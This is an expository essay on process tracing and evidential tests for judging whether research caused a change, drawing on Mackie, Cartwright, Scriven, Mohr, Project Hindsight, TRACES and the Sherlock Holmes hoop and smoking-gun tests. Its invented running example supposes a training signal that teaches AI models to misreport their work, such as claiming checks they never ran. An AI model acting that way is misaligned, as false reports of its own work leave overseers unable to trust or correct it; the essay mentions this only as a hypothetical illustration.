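# Process tracing and its evidential tests for judging whether research caused a change

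## What it means to say that research caused a change

Process tracing is a method for judging what caused a single event using evidence from that event's history, such as dated documents, testimony and the order in which things happened. Political scientists developed it to explain wars, revolutions and policy decisions, and evaluators of public programs have since adopted it. It also suits the narrower question of whether a piece of research changed what a company or government did, which funders and researchers often ask but seldom answer well.

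The following case is invented, including the paper and the laboratory. In March an outside group publishes a paper about a training signal, one of the scores an AI developer uses to reward a model during training. The group finds that models trained on this signal learn to misreport their work, for instance by claiming to have run checks they never ran. In June a laboratory releases a new model with a system card, the safety report a developer publishes alongside a model, in which it states that it has stopped using the signal. The group's funder wants to know whether the paper caused the change.

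The dates are consistent with the paper having caused the change, but also with other explanations. The laboratory may have found the problem itself, since its engineers see far more of their own models than any outsider does. The fault may have become visible to everyone at about the same time, once models took on longer tasks, and that could have prompted both the paper and the change. The laboratory may have dropped the signal, which needed hours of human grading, to save money. A customer or a regulator may have objected after receiving a false report from a model. Or a competitor may have announced in April that it had dropped the signal, and the laboratory did not want to be the last one using it.

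Some of these accounts may describe effects of the paper. If the customer objected because its staff had read the paper, the objection is a step on the route from the paper to the change, but if the customer had never heard of the paper, the objection is a competing explanation. The complaint alone doesn't show which is true, so one has to find out what the customer knew and when.

### Four claims that sound alike

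"The paper caused the change" can mean that the paper was necessary, that it was one contributor, that it sped the change up, or that it altered only the wording of the system card. These claims differ in what they imply would have happened if the group had never published. If the paper was necessary, the laboratory would have kept using the signal. If the paper sped the change up, the laboratory would have stopped using the signal anyway, but later. If the paper altered only the wording, the laboratory would have stopped in the same month, but the card would have described the matter differently or left it out. The claim that the paper was one contributor doesn't settle what would have happened, because it concerns how the laboratory actually reached its decision.

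Lawyers turn first to necessity when they judge whether one thing caused another. Stewarts' *Causation* (2021), a law firm's overview of clinical negligence cases, gives the usual "but for" test, which is met if it is more likely than not that the injury would not have occurred without the breach of duty. The overview treats "material contribution" to an injury under a separate heading, so the law too uses more than one notion of cause.

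Under the counterfactual test, a paper caused a change only if the change would not have happened without it. A paper can fail this test for reasons that have little to do with the paper. Suppose the laboratory had already scheduled a July review of all its training signals that would certainly have caught the fault. It would then have dropped the signal whatever the outside group did. Yet the paper may still have caused the signal's removal in June, in the ordinary sense of "caused". In *Single Case Causes* (2015), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright points to familiar counterexamples of this kind against the idea that "c caused e" implies "e would not have occurred without c".

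Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, argues that a cause can be neither necessary nor sufficient for its effect. His example is a house fire that experts conclude was caused by an electrical short-circuit. They know that the short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have set the same house alight. They also know that it was not sufficient, since the house would not have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. On Mackie's account, they mean that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough for a fire, although other sets would have been enough too. He called such a part an inus condition, from the initials of "insufficient", "necessary", "unnecessary" and "sufficient".

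In the invented case, the set might consist of the paper, a training lead who happened to read it, a cheap substitute for the signal, and a training run about to begin. Without the paper, the other three would not have produced the change in June.

Mackie's analysis has a further clause that people who claim credit tend to forget. Saying that the short-circuit caused the fire usually also means saying that no other sufficient set of conditions was present, unless that set also included the short-circuit. Anyone who says that the paper contributed in this sense is therefore also rejecting rival explanations, such as a budget cut already under way that would have removed the signal by itself in the same month. The standard version of the account fails when two complete sets of conditions are present at once, and Mackie conceded that in special cases a cause can be neither necessary nor even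 non-redundant.

He also gave an example that applies to the customer who has read the paper. A cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured, so he cannot bat in the second innings and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat, but the injury caused both. Similarly, if a paper reached a laboratory through both the laboratory's own engineers and an angry customer, neither route would be necessary for the change, but the paper would be.

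Program evaluators adopted much of this. John Mayne's *Making causal claims* (2012) applied it to public interventions, which on their own are usually neither necessary nor sufficient for a result but can be a necessary element in a package that was sufficient. Evaluators have not settled on one meaning of "cause", though. Markus Palenberg's *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis* (2023) identifies several in Mayne's approach, including the counterfactual one (would the result have happened anyway?) and the generative one (what produced it?), and describes how Mayne's thinking shifted on whether the approach should answer counterfactual questions.

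To say that the paper sped the change up is to say that it was necessary for the change to happen by a certain date. With a review due in July, the paper was not necessary for the signal's removal, but it may have been necessary for its removal by June. That difference can be quite important. If the June model reached millions of users, removing the signal a month earlier kept them from getting a model with the fault. The claim is also harder to support than it looks, because it requires a reason to think that the review would have happened on time and would have found the problem. A dated plan for the July review would be useful evidence.

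A paper may change only what a company says about a practice, and outsiders are badly placed to notice this. Suppose the laboratory dropped the signal from training in January to save money. In March the paper damages the signal's reputation. In June the laboratory adds a sentence to the system card saying it no longer uses the signal, because readers will now ask. The paper caused the sentence but not the change in training, yet the public record looks the same as it would if the paper had caused both. A published statement shows when a company disclosed a practice, which may be months after the practice began.

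### Why a single decision has no control group

A medical trial estimates a drug's effect by randomly assigning some patients to take it and others not to, then comparing the two groups. The laboratory made its decision about the signal only once, and there is no identical laboratory without the paper to compare it with.

The obvious substitutes are poor. Other laboratories could read the paper on the day it appeared, so none of them is an untreated comparison, and they differ in their costs, customers and models. Comparing the same laboratory in February and June is also unreliable, because the competitor's announcement, the savings and the customer's complaint all fall between those dates and could also explain any difference.

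Even a proper experiment would not answer the funder's question. If the group had sent its paper privately to twenty of forty laboratories, chosen at random, and more of those twenty had dropped the signal than of the other twenty, the group would have learned that the paper led some laboratories to drop it. The group would still not know whether the paper led this laboratory to do so, since a few of the other twenty would have dropped the signal too. Cartwright argues more generally that a positive trial establishes that the treatment caused improvement in at least some of the treated individuals but does not identify them. She calls such results anonymous.

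Many people in evidence-based medicine and policy conclude that nobody can reliably say what caused an outcome in one particular individual. Cartwright reconstructs their reasoning as resting on two premises and rejects both. The first is that a claim about a single cause implies a claim about what would have happened otherwise, but familiar counterexamples show that it doesn't always. The second is that no one can have compelling evidence about what would have happened otherwise, but we sometimes do have good evidence of this, for instance when a well-supported law covers the case. The sceptics' position is also awkward because the trials they prize are themselves evidence about causes in single individuals, though the trials don't identify which ones.

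She argues that evidence can bear directly on a particular causal claim, without our having to consider what would have happened otherwise. This requires that some set of causal principles, however complicated, holds for the individual in question, so that the cause and its helpers were together enough to produce the effect. The condition is easy to accept for an emetic and a stomach, but much harder to accept for a committee of engineers, since nobody can write down the principles by which a paper and a worried manager together produce a decision. The argument still helps to sort the four claims. We can investigate whether the paper contributed by looking at what happened, but to tell whether it was necessary, or only sped things up, we must also judge what the laboratory would have done without it.

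### Evidence from inside the case

Bennett and Checkel (2012), in *Process Tracing*, define a case as an instance of a class of events, and within-case evidence as evidence from inside the period, place or topic that defines the limits of the case. Here the class is changes in how laboratories train models, and the case is one laboratory's handling of one signal, say from the autumn before the paper until the June release. The investigator chooses these limits, and one who starts in March will miss the decision that the laboratory made in January.

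Such evidence can be a single email rather than a score for each of many cases. Bennett and Checkel use the political scientists Henry Brady and David Collier's distinction between observations that fill the rows of a data set, which are used in statistical analysis, and observations about context, process or mechanism, which are used to study a single case.

Bennett and Checkel illustrate the idea with a row of fifty dominoes found lying flat on a table. The first domino may have knocked down the last by way of the others, or wind or a bump of the table may have flattened them. To find out which happened, an investigator can check what each account implies about the middle of the row, such as whether anybody heard the dominoes fall one after another and how the fallen pieces lie. Bennett and Checkel add that both may have contributed, since the table may have been shaking while the dominoes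 were striking each other. The laboratory's decision probably had a similar mix of causes.

Cartwright lists the kinds of evidence to look for. She imagines that she swallowed poison by mistake, took an emetic, vomited and survived, and asks what evidence she has that the emetic saved her. The table lists her answers alongside what an investigator with access to the laboratory's records might look for.

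| Kind of evidence | The emetic | The training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of other causes | Few people survive this poison unaided, and she took no antidote | No savings round, complaint or earlier internal finding concerned the signal |
| Helping factors in place | She took the emetic before her body absorbed too much poison | Someone with authority over training read the paper before the June model's training ended |
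| Intermediate steps | She vomited | The team tested the signal on its own model after March |
| Side effects of the cause at work | The vomit contained much of the poison | The laboratory also fixed a minor flaw that only the paper had described |
| Character of the effect | The timing and size of her recovery matched the dose that remained | The laboratory removed exactly the signal in the paper and kept its close relatives |

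On Cartwright's account, none of these items is worth much unless the link between the evidence and the conclusion is strong, we have grounds for thinking it strong, and the evidence is what it seems to be. For example, an engineer who recalls that "we tested it in April" may be sincerely misremembering a test from February. Political scientists sort items of evidence into four tests by how much each can prove, and some use Bayes' rule to attach probabilities to them.

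Some of the best evidence plays no part in the events. Bennett and Checkel call it diagnostic and compare it to the dye that doctors inject before a heart scan, which does nothing to the heart but shows where the blood goes. A log of who at the laboratory downloaded the paper, and when, would be evidence of this kind. So would staff's explanations of the decision to each other in private, when they had no need to please the public.

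### Process tracing, contribution claims and rival explanations

Bennett and Checkel define process tracing as "the analysis of evidence on processes, sequences, and conjunctures of events ...", carried out to develop or test hypotheses about the causal mechanisms that might explain the case. The name comes from American cognitive psychology of the late 1960s or early 1970s, where it referred to ways of following the intermediate steps in a person's thinking. The political scientist Alexander George borrowed it in 1979 for the study of historical cases.

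Critics have objected that the method has no natural stopping point, because there are always smaller steps between any two steps. For example, the engineer had many thoughts between reading the paper and emailing about it. Bennett and Checkel accept that this makes explanations by mechanism always provisional, but reply that researchers can still defend a decision about where to stop. In practice, it is reasonable to stop where the rival explanations no longer differ. If every account of the June decision agrees on what went on in the engineer's head, researchers have no reason to investigate it.

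A contribution claim is a specific, testable statement that a named piece of work helped cause a named change. An example is "In April the laboratory's training team repeated the paper's experiment on its own model, and the result led the team to remove the signal before the June release." Records could contradict the test, month, team or reason given in this claim. "The paper influenced the laboratory" is too vague to qualify, because almost nothing could show it to be false.

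The word "contribution" is deliberately modest. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), a review of the evaluation approach that Mayne founded, describes the task as assembling the best possible evidence that a program contributed to an outcome, rather than proving that the program caused it. In *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, Mayne (2019) argued that a credible claim still needs a causal narrative, and that the opinions of the people involved about the contribution are not central to establishing it. On this view, the research group's belief in its own influence is weak evidence, and so is a gracious remark from the laboratory. An engineer's memory of what was discussed at the April meeting is more useful because it describes a step in the process.

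A rival explanation is another account of why the same change happened. Each of the four claims is about a different change, so each has its own rivals. If the claim is that the paper altered the wording of the system card, the laboratory's savings are irrelevant, and the rival to examine might be a new disclosure rule from its lawyers. If the claim is that the paper brought the removal forward, the rival might be an earlier release date that moved up the whole schedule.

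Cartwright notes that once an investigator has eliminated every alternative, the conclusion follows with no further assumptions. But rival explanations may be true together, which limits what elimination can achieve. Proof that the signal was costly would not rule out the paper as a cause, since the cost may be why the paper found a willing audience. The list of alternatives is also never known to be complete. Bennett and Checkel advise including every explanation that anyone has proposed, and never treating the remaining one as certain, because someone may yet think of another. For example, the laboratory might have dropped the signal in June because it had moved to new training software that did not support it, and a funder who asked only about the paper, the savings, the customer and the competitor would not find this out.

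## Early attempts to trace results back to causes, 1963–1976

In the 1960s two American government agencies tried to find out what research had contributed to technology. Both picked finished products and traced each one back to the research behind it. An investigator who starts from a product knows there is a result to explain, whereas one who starts from a paper may find that it had no effect. The agencies came to nearly opposite conclusions about basic research, meaning research done to understand something rather than to solve a set problem. Much of the difference came from decisions they made before looking at any evidence.

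### Project Hindsight

Harold Brown, the Defense Department's director of research and engineering, set up Project Hindsight in July 1965. The department was facing questions about its research budget, including whether it could cut spending and rely on research that NASA and the National Science Foundation already funded.

For a pilot study by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, reported in *Management Factors Affecting Research and Exploratory Development*, Bastress, Bovarnick and colleagues (1965) traced 87 pieces of work behind six weapon systems. They classed 59 as exploratory development, which is work aimed at a specific military problem, and only about a dozen as research. They thought this partly reflected how weapons get built, since most of the new ideas were developed to meet a weapon's requirements. But they also saw a weakness in their method, because basic knowledge had usually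 reached the textbooks before engineers used it, and the engineers did not know who had produced it.

The full project covered twenty weapons and pieces of equipment, among them the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, an antisubmarine torpedo, two sea mines, a howitzer, a night-vision scope, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. Teams of the department's own scientists and engineers compared each system with the one it replaced. They listed the advances used only in the new system, then traced each one back through files and interviews to the points where somebody had a new idea and tried it out. They spent about three months on each system and went back no further than 1945.

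Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, called these points "research or exploratory development events". In the final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), he defined an event as "the occurrence of a novel idea" and the scientific and engineering work that examined or tested it. He wanted each event to be short enough to fall under one manager and one funding policy, because the department wanted to use the events to learn how to manage research. The teams documented 710 events and estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

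Isenson and Chalmers Sherwin, a former deputy director of the office, had already published the main results in *Project Hindsight* (1967), which compared the new weapons with similar ones in use 10 to 20 years earlier. They found that the improvement came largely from many innovations working together, and that only a tenth of these innovations existed when engineers designed the older weapons. They reported that nearly 95 percent of the 710 events had begun with a recognized defense need, while 0.3 percent, or about two events, came from undirected science.

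The project was also meant to produce an index of the value bought by each research dollar, but it never did. The pilot study had shown why this would be hard. The new torpedo's guidance system could search an area quickly, but this was useful only because the torpedo was fast. Its speed depended on new fuel and a new motor, which in turn required a different propeller, less noise from the water and better signal processing. Each advance was an indispensable part of a set, in Mackie's sense, and no calculation can divide the torpedo's performance among them.

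Readers began to object before the project had finished. The journalist Daniel Greenberg, writing in *Science* about a preview in 1966, concluded that it gave the department little justification for its heavy spending on undirected research. He also reported that officials at the National Science Foundation and the Office of Science and Technology had been unhappy with a draft, in which the authors concluded that recent undirected research had contributed very little to the weapons they studied. In the published version they wrote that recent research had contributed most when it was oriented toward a purpose. Early letter writers to *Science* complained that the search covered too short a period.

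Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over fifty years or more. They suggested that it reaches engineers mainly in a compressed form, as general theory or through handbooks, textbooks and university courses. They also thought an investigator could in principle go further back in steps, for example by comparing a military radio of 1966 with one of 1916. But nearly every part would differ, and the history of the older radio would be harder to reconstruct.

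The project's own figures support the complaint about time. Directed basic research, done to solve an assigned problem, took about nine years to appear in a weapon, and some undirected research took twenty years or more. The teams traced weapons from the 1950s and 1960s back only to 1945, so much of the undirected research that mattered would have been too old to count.

### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the oral contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (trapping molecules in frozen gas to study them). It charts the major research and development events that led to each one, in some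 cases going back to the 1850s. A second volume (1969) contains the working papers behind the charts, with references.

The researchers sorted the events into three classes. Nonmission research sought knowledge without special regard for its use. Mission-oriented research gathered information for a specific application before anyone designed a prototype. Development and application covered prototypes and engineering for a product intended for sale.

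The chart for ferrites, for example, begins in 1895 with nonmission research on the chemistry of crystals. Later events, some many years apart, come from telecommunications, ceramics and magnetic theory, with a cluster in the 1930s. The chart ends in the early 1950s, when ferrites were first used commercially, in computers. Across all five innovations, the researchers classed about 70 percent of events as nonmission research, and these were most frequent twenty to thirty years before the innovation.

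| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Technologies | Twenty weapons and pieces of military equipment | Five civilian innovations |
| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| End of the search | A working weapon, often an improved version of an older one | First introduction of the innovation |
| What counted as an event | A new idea and the work that tested it | A major research or development step toward the innovation |
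| Share from basic research | 0.3 percent "undirected" | About 70 percent "nonmission" |

### How much the start date explains

The timing of the TRACES events gives a rough idea of how a later start date would have changed the results. Twenty years before an innovation, 70 percent of the nonmission events had already happened, compared with 38 percent of the mission-oriented ones. If the researchers had found 100 events, 70 of them nonmission, and had counted only those from the last twenty years before each innovation, they would have kept 21 nonmission events. They would also have kept about 19 of the other 30 if all of these followed the mission-oriented pattern, and up to 30 if the development work came late. The share of nonmission research would have fallen from 70 percent to between 41 and 53 percent.

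That is a large drop, but the figure is still far above 0.3 percent. Different definitions explain part of the remaining gap. Hindsight counted research as undirected if it did not clearly belong to a larger program coordinated by an agency with a practical mission, which mostly meant small projects by one or two university researchers. TRACES instead classified research by what had motivated it. A physicist who studied crystals out of curiosity within a large Navy program could therefore count as doing directed research in Hindsight and nonmission research in TRACES. The TRACES teams also classified their events independently, with less shared guidance than the Hindsight teams had.

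Comparing each weapon with its predecessor also excluded older science. The old missile and the new one both depended on Newton's laws, so those laws never appeared as a difference between them. Isenson recognized this, citing the laws of Newton and Kepler and Maxwell's equations as knowledge that engineers had learned as undergraduates. He considered such education a major benefit of undirected research. But an event had to be a novel idea that somebody tested, so a lecture course could not count as one.

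The results also depended on where each study ended its search. Much of Hindsight concerned improvements to existing kinds of weapon, such as the second Minuteman, and improvements tend to come from engineering. TRACES stopped when an innovation first came into use, so it did not count the engineering that made later video recorders better than the first.

Both sets of percentages also give every event equal weight, so the transistor counts for as much as a change to a torpedo's motor. The pilot study's consultants had looked at several hundred ideas and thought that only two were major breakthroughs, the transistor and a high-temperature shock tube for studying gases, both of which came from research.

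The Defense Department found that nearly all the knowledge in its weapons came from work it had supported directly or indirectly, and the foundation found that most events came from the kind of research it existed to fund. Each result favored the agency that paid for the study, but the choices of what to study were defensible. A manager deciding how to run a laboratory next year has good reason to study recent, directed work, and someone asking where the electron microscope came from has good reason to go back a century.

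Neither study could show whether the product would have appeared without a given event. Hindsight's teams examined only research that had certainly been useful, and the pilot study's consultants gathered no comparison sample of unused research. For a funder who wants to know about one paper, the more serious problem is that the teams asked what had gone into a result but did not systematically ask what else might have produced it.

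### The modus operandi method

Michael Scriven, a philosopher who became an evaluator of public programs, proposed a method that starts from the alternatives to a suspected cause. His article on it appeared in 1974 and again in 1976. He called it the modus operandi method, after the detective's term for a criminal's characteristic way of working, because causes also have characteristic ways of working. Mohr (1999) summarizes it in *The Qualitative Method of Impact Analysis*. An investigator suspects that a particular program caused an event, but there are several other possible causes, each with a known "signature". If the program's signature is present and the others are absent, the investigator concludes that the program was the cause.

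The first step is to list the possible causes of this kind of event. Scriven (2008) observed in *A Summative Evaluation of RCT Methodology* that every detective knows the list for murder and every competent mechanic knows the list for a brake failure, though they may never have written it down. The list depends on how far back the investigator wants to go. For a murder, the distant causes are motives and the nearer ones are suspects. The Hindsight and TRACES researchers also had to choose how far back to go when they set their start dates.

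Next the investigator states what traces each cause would have left if it had been at work. Scriven calls these traces a set of footprints, short for a near cause and long for a remote one. According to Mohr, they can include the events that lead from the cause to the effect, as well as side events that accompany the cause without producing the effect. A doctor relies on such traces when diagnosing a disease from two or three critical symptoms, as does a mechanic who feels which hoses are hot and concludes that the thermostat has stuck.

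A good signature is one that other causes are unlikely to leave. *Modus operandi*, a guide on the BetterEvaluation website, describes a leadership program in New Zealand's public service in which participants wrote development plans. A later promotion would prove little, since capable people get promoted anyway. The evaluator therefore looked for a sequence in which the plan identified an experience the participant lacked, and the participant then sought it out and took a more senior job to get it.

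The investigator then checks the facts of the case against each chain and keeps only the causes whose chains are complete. An investigator could apply this method to the invented laboratory that dropped a training signal in June, three months after an outside group criticized it.

| Possible cause | Chain it would leave | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| The outside paper | Training staff read it, repeat the test on their own model, and send the result to whoever decides | All of it, from March to May |
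| The laboratory's own discovery | An internal report of the fault from before March, then a proposal to drop the signal | A complaint about the signal's speed, but no report of the fault |
| Cost | A budget review names the signal, and a manager approves a cheaper substitute | All of it, in April and May |
| An angry customer | A complaint reaches the training staff | A complaint, which the support desk closed without passing on |
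| A competitor's announcement | Training staff discuss it before the decision | No mention until July |

The investigator can rule out the laboratory's own discovery, the customer and the competitor, but the paper and the cost both have complete chains. Under Scriven's rule, they are therefore co-causes. The rule makes sense if the decision memo relies on both the test result and the savings. It needs more care if the manager had approved the substitute for August. In that case, the cost chain would not reach the removal in June, and the paper would be the cause of that removal even though the signal was going to disappear anyway.

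In Scriven's baseball example, an outfielder makes an easy catch while a teammate stands behind him, ready to take the ball if he misses. The batter would have been out either way, but nobody doubts who caught the ball. Some people defend the counterfactual test by describing the effect more precisely, as the catch at the moment it happened. Scriven replies that the backup cause could have produced the same effect at the same moment. On his account, the method needs no claim about what would have happened otherwise, so it cannot answer a funder who asks that. An investigator who finds two complete causal chains can report that both causes were at work, but not whether either would have been enough alone.

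### General elimination methodology

By 2008 Scriven was arguing with people who wanted governments to fund only programs that had shown their effects in randomized trials. He restated his method as "general elimination methodology", a name he chose partly because its initials, GEM, suggested something more valuable than the "gold standard", as randomized trials were often called. The steps were the same, but he now made explicit the assumption that every event above the quantum scale has a cause. If something must have caused the change, ruling out some candidates makes the remaining ones more likely.

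He also claimed that the method is the logic underneath all causal reasoning that goes beyond direct observation. A randomized trial is one way to rule out alternative explanations, and its results need the same scrutiny as any others, because patients or pupils who know they are getting a new treatment may respond to the attention. He pointed out that scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer in humans without any randomized trials on people. Pathologists also don't need such a trial to determine the cause of death in an autopsy.

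Scriven gave an example from his own work on aid to very poor farmers in East Africa. After he and his colleagues established that the farmers' welfare had improved substantially once the aid arrived and stayed better for a few years, they checked for more than a dozen other possible causes. These included government help that had reached the village, other charities, an inspired local leader, money from relatives with jobs elsewhere, higher prices for milk or calves, good weather, and better feed or veterinary medicine. He described this process as laborious but essentially an extension of common sense.

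TASO's *General Elimination Methodology*, a guide from a British center for evidence on higher education, summarizes an evaluation by Salazar and colleagues (2019) of a 1998 campaign to protect a threatened parrot on the island of Bonaire. The evaluators asked people with a stake in the matter why the parrot population had changed, then checked their answers against government reports, scientific papers and newspapers. They attributed the increase largely to less poaching and less demand for pet parrots, which they in turn attributed to a combination of law enforcement, marketing (including the campaign) and environmental education in schools. The evaluation therefore identified the campaign as one of several contributors but did not establish how many parrots it had saved.

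TASO found relatively few published uses of the method, most of them in conservation. It also compared the checks to some of the four tests that political scientists later devised for process tracing.

### Mohr's physical causation

Scriven's early article showed how to identify a cause without a control group but did not define "cause". Critics could therefore object that social science accepted only the counterfactual definition, and that a single-case study could not meet it. Mohr, a specialist in program evaluation at the University of Michigan, tried to supply a definition.

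Mohr distinguishes two kinds of causation. Factual causation is a relation between facts, such as that a former prisoner had steady work and that he committed no more crimes. It depends on what would have happened otherwise. Physical causation is a relation between events in the world, a force and the motion it produces, as when a skidding car knocks over a lamp post. He argues that an investigator can establish physical causation from one case by finding the connection between the force and the motion.

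He illustrates this with a woman found dead in a car that has crashed into a tree. She may have died of a heart attack before the crash or from the crash itself. An autopsy could show that the heart attack killed her, even if the crash would have killed her a moment later. The counterfactual test would wrongly rule out the heart attack as the cause, because she would have died without it. Mohr adds that doctors may have first learned what a heart attack looks like from studies with control groups, but that this makes no difference because nobody is using a control group to find out how this woman died.

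Decisions leave no tissue to examine, so Mohr treats a person's reasons as physical causes. People have many reasons to do many things at any time, and the "operative reason" is the strongest one, which produces the behavior. He regards it as a physiological state that the person may be unaware of, so people can be wrong about why they acted. To show that a reason was operative, the investigator should establish that the person had it, that it was strong compared with other considerations at the time, that it left other signs of being at work, and that the person meant to do what they did. This advice is useful even to someone who doubts that reasons are physiological states. In the laboratory's case, the investigator would find out whether the training lead who read the paper also worried about the same problem in other settings, perhaps by asking for similar tests on other signals.

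In a concession that matters a good deal for research, Mohr also says that the information taught in a nutrition program does not physically cause people to eat well. It helps people who already want to eat well, so an evaluator has to judge its effect by counterfactual reasoning.

A research paper often works like the nutrition lesson. This is so if the laboratory's engineers already wanted honest models and learned from the paper only that one signal was producing dishonest ones. An investigator can still trace how the engineers learned of the fault, just as Mohr would trace whether drivers read about a police crackdown on speeding, saw it on television or heard about it from an officer. But to show that this knowledge led the engineers to act, the investigator must judge what they would have done without it. Mohr's defense therefore applies better to a paper that frightened the engineers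 than to one that informed them.

### The missing suspect

Elimination works only if the list of possible causes includes the real one. Mohr thinks an investigator can almost never claim to have ruled out every other cause, and that randomized experiments come closest to an exception. Even a complete elimination, he adds, would show only that nothing else did cause the event, not that nothing else would have caused it otherwise. He therefore puts more weight on the signature of the suspected cause than on the absence of the others. If a driver learned about the crackdown from the officer who gave her a ticket, an investigator need not speculate about other ways she might have heard of it.

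Scriven holds that investigators work from their existing list of possible causes and extend it when necessary. He admits that when an effect is new, they may not be sure the list is complete. But he holds causal claims to the standard of courts and working scientists, which is proof beyond reasonable doubt, and being able to imagine an unnamed alternative is not enough to make a doubt reasonable. Later writers accounted for unlisted causes by assigning them a probability.

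The answer is strong for brake failures, because mechanics have seen thousands of them and know what usually goes wrong. It is weaker for the training signal, because few people have watched a laboratory drop one and most of those who have work at laboratories, so an outsider's list of possible causes is partly guesswork. An easy way to lengthen the list would be to ask several of the staff what else was going on that spring before mentioning the paper.

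Scriven's demand for a complete chain can also lead an investigator to rule out a real cause. An autopsy can find the marks of a heart attack, but people delete messages and make decisions in unrecorded conversations. A gap in the chain may mean that the step never happened or only that no record of it survives. The pilot study's consultants had met the same problem with knowledge from textbooks, which had certainly reached the engineers but left no record of how. Before ruling out a cause, the investigator has to ask whether the missing step would have left a record.

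## The four tests of process tracing, 1997–2017

Political scientists who studied wars and crises one at a time also had to decide how to interpret missing records. In a 2005 book that Bennett and Checkel quote, Alexander George and Andrew Bennett described searching histories, archives and interview transcripts for the steps that a theory implies, much as Scriven looked for a complete chain. Researchers still have to decide how much to conclude from finding one step or failing to find another. Many now use four tests that another political scientist proposed in 1997.

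### Certainty and uniqueness

Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, advises researchers to derive predictions from a theory and compare them with the record. He uses "prediction" for past events as well as future ones. A prediction can be about how often, where, in what order or in what form something happened. If the theory is about a decision, the people who made the decision should have spoken and acted in ways that fit the theory. For example, if commercial competition causes war, leaders who choose war should give commercial reasons for it.

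His four tests depend on two properties of a prediction. Certainty is how likely an investigator is to find the predicted evidence if the explanation is true. Uniqueness is the extent to which only that explanation predicts the evidence. Both are matters of degree, and later writers expressed them as probabilities.

The certainty and uniqueness of evidence can depend on where an investigator looks. Leaders who go to war over trade may talk only about honor in public, so a speech about trade is far from certain even if trade was the real motive. It isn't unique either, since a leader with other motives might mention trade to win over merchants. The minutes of a secret cabinet meeting are better on both counts, because ministers there have less reason to hide a commercial motive or to invent one.

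### The four tests

A hoop test uses evidence that would almost certainly exist if a claim were true, but that might also exist if it were false. For example, a person who committed a burglary in London must have been there that night. The police can drop the case against a suspect who was in Paris, but being in London is weak evidence of guilt because millions of other people were there too.

A smoking-gun test uses evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were false. A suspect found standing over the body with a smoking gun looks guilty, but few murderers are caught that way, so the lack of a gun doesn't clear a suspect. A straw-in-the-wind test uses evidence that might turn up whether the claim is true or false, so finding it or not finding it shifts confidence only slightly.

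A doubly decisive test relies on evidence that is both certain and unique. If a camera covered the only door and filmed the burglar's face, the film would show whether the accused was the burglar.

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, set out how passing or failing each test affects a claim and its rivals. He built on Bennett's version of the tests, which classifies them by whether passing is necessary for accepting a claim, sufficient, both or neither.

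| Test | Passing is | The claim, if it passes | The claim, if it fails | Rivals, if it passes | Rivals, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Neither | Relevant but not confirmed | Slightly weaker | Slightly weaker | Slightly stronger |
| Hoop | Necessary | Relevant but not confirmed | Eliminated | Somewhat weaker | Somewhat stronger |
| Smoking gun | Sufficient | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker | Substantially weaker | Somewhat stronger |
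| Doubly decisive | Both | Confirmed | Eliminated | Eliminated | Substantially stronger |

Failing a hoop test eliminates a claim but only somewhat strengthens its rivals, probably because several rivals usually remain and the failure does not help distinguish among them.

Collier warns against taking the categories rigidly, and adds that social scientists can seldom eliminate a hypothesis for good. Which test a piece of evidence belongs to depends on what the investigator already knows, the study's assumptions and the exact wording of the hypothesis, so two careful people can assign the same evidence to different tests.

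### A worked example

Collier demonstrates the tests on "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story. The racehorse Silver Blaze, the favorite for a big race, has vanished from its stable, and its trainer, John Straker, is dead from a savage blow to the head. The stable boy failed to guard the horse that night because somebody put opium in his supper. The obvious suspect is Fitzroy Simpson, who had been lurking around the stable for inside information about the race.

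Holmes concludes that the horse killed Straker, its trainer. Straker had a motive for making it lose, so he took it out at night to give it an injury nobody would detect, and it kicked him. Collier treats the suspects as hypotheses and the clues as evidence.

| Clue | Hypothesis | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straker's pocket held a bill for expensive women's clothing that his wife knew nothing about | A love affair started the chain of events | Straw in the wind | Slight support, since he may have needed money |
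| The dog did nothing in the night | Straker took the horse | Straw in the wind | Slight support, since the dog probably knew the visitor |
| Simpson carried a possible weapon | Simpson killed Straker | Hoop | Passes and stays a suspect |
| Simpson seemed timid, but the blow was savage | Simpson killed Straker | Hoop or straw in the wind | Fails, or becomes less likely |
| Only Straker's household could have put curry, which hid the opium, in the boy's mutton | The chain of events began in the household | Smoking gun | Confirmed |
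| The same curry | Simpson killed Straker | Hoop | Fails |
| Straker had an unusual surgical knife | Straker planned to harm the horse | Smoking gun or straw in the wind | Confirmed, or more likely |
| Some sheep were lame | Straker practiced the injury | Straw in the wind | Slight support |
| The blow shattered Straker's head | Straker killed himself | Hoop | Fails |
| Straker had a candle and matches, and the horse vanished at night | The horse killed Straker | Straw in the wind | Slight support |
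| The form of death was very unusual | The horse killed Straker | Straw in the wind | Slight support |

The curry appears twice because the class of a piece of evidence depends on the hypothesis being tested. The curry confirms that the trouble began in Straker's household, and by the same reasoning it counts against the hypothesis that a stranger was responsible.

The knife is a smoking gun if the investigator thinks a trainer could have no innocent use for it. An investigator who finds it merely odd would class it as a straw in the wind, since Straker might have had it with him by coincidence. Collier leaves both readings open. The definitions of the tests cannot settle which is right, though more facts about the knife might.

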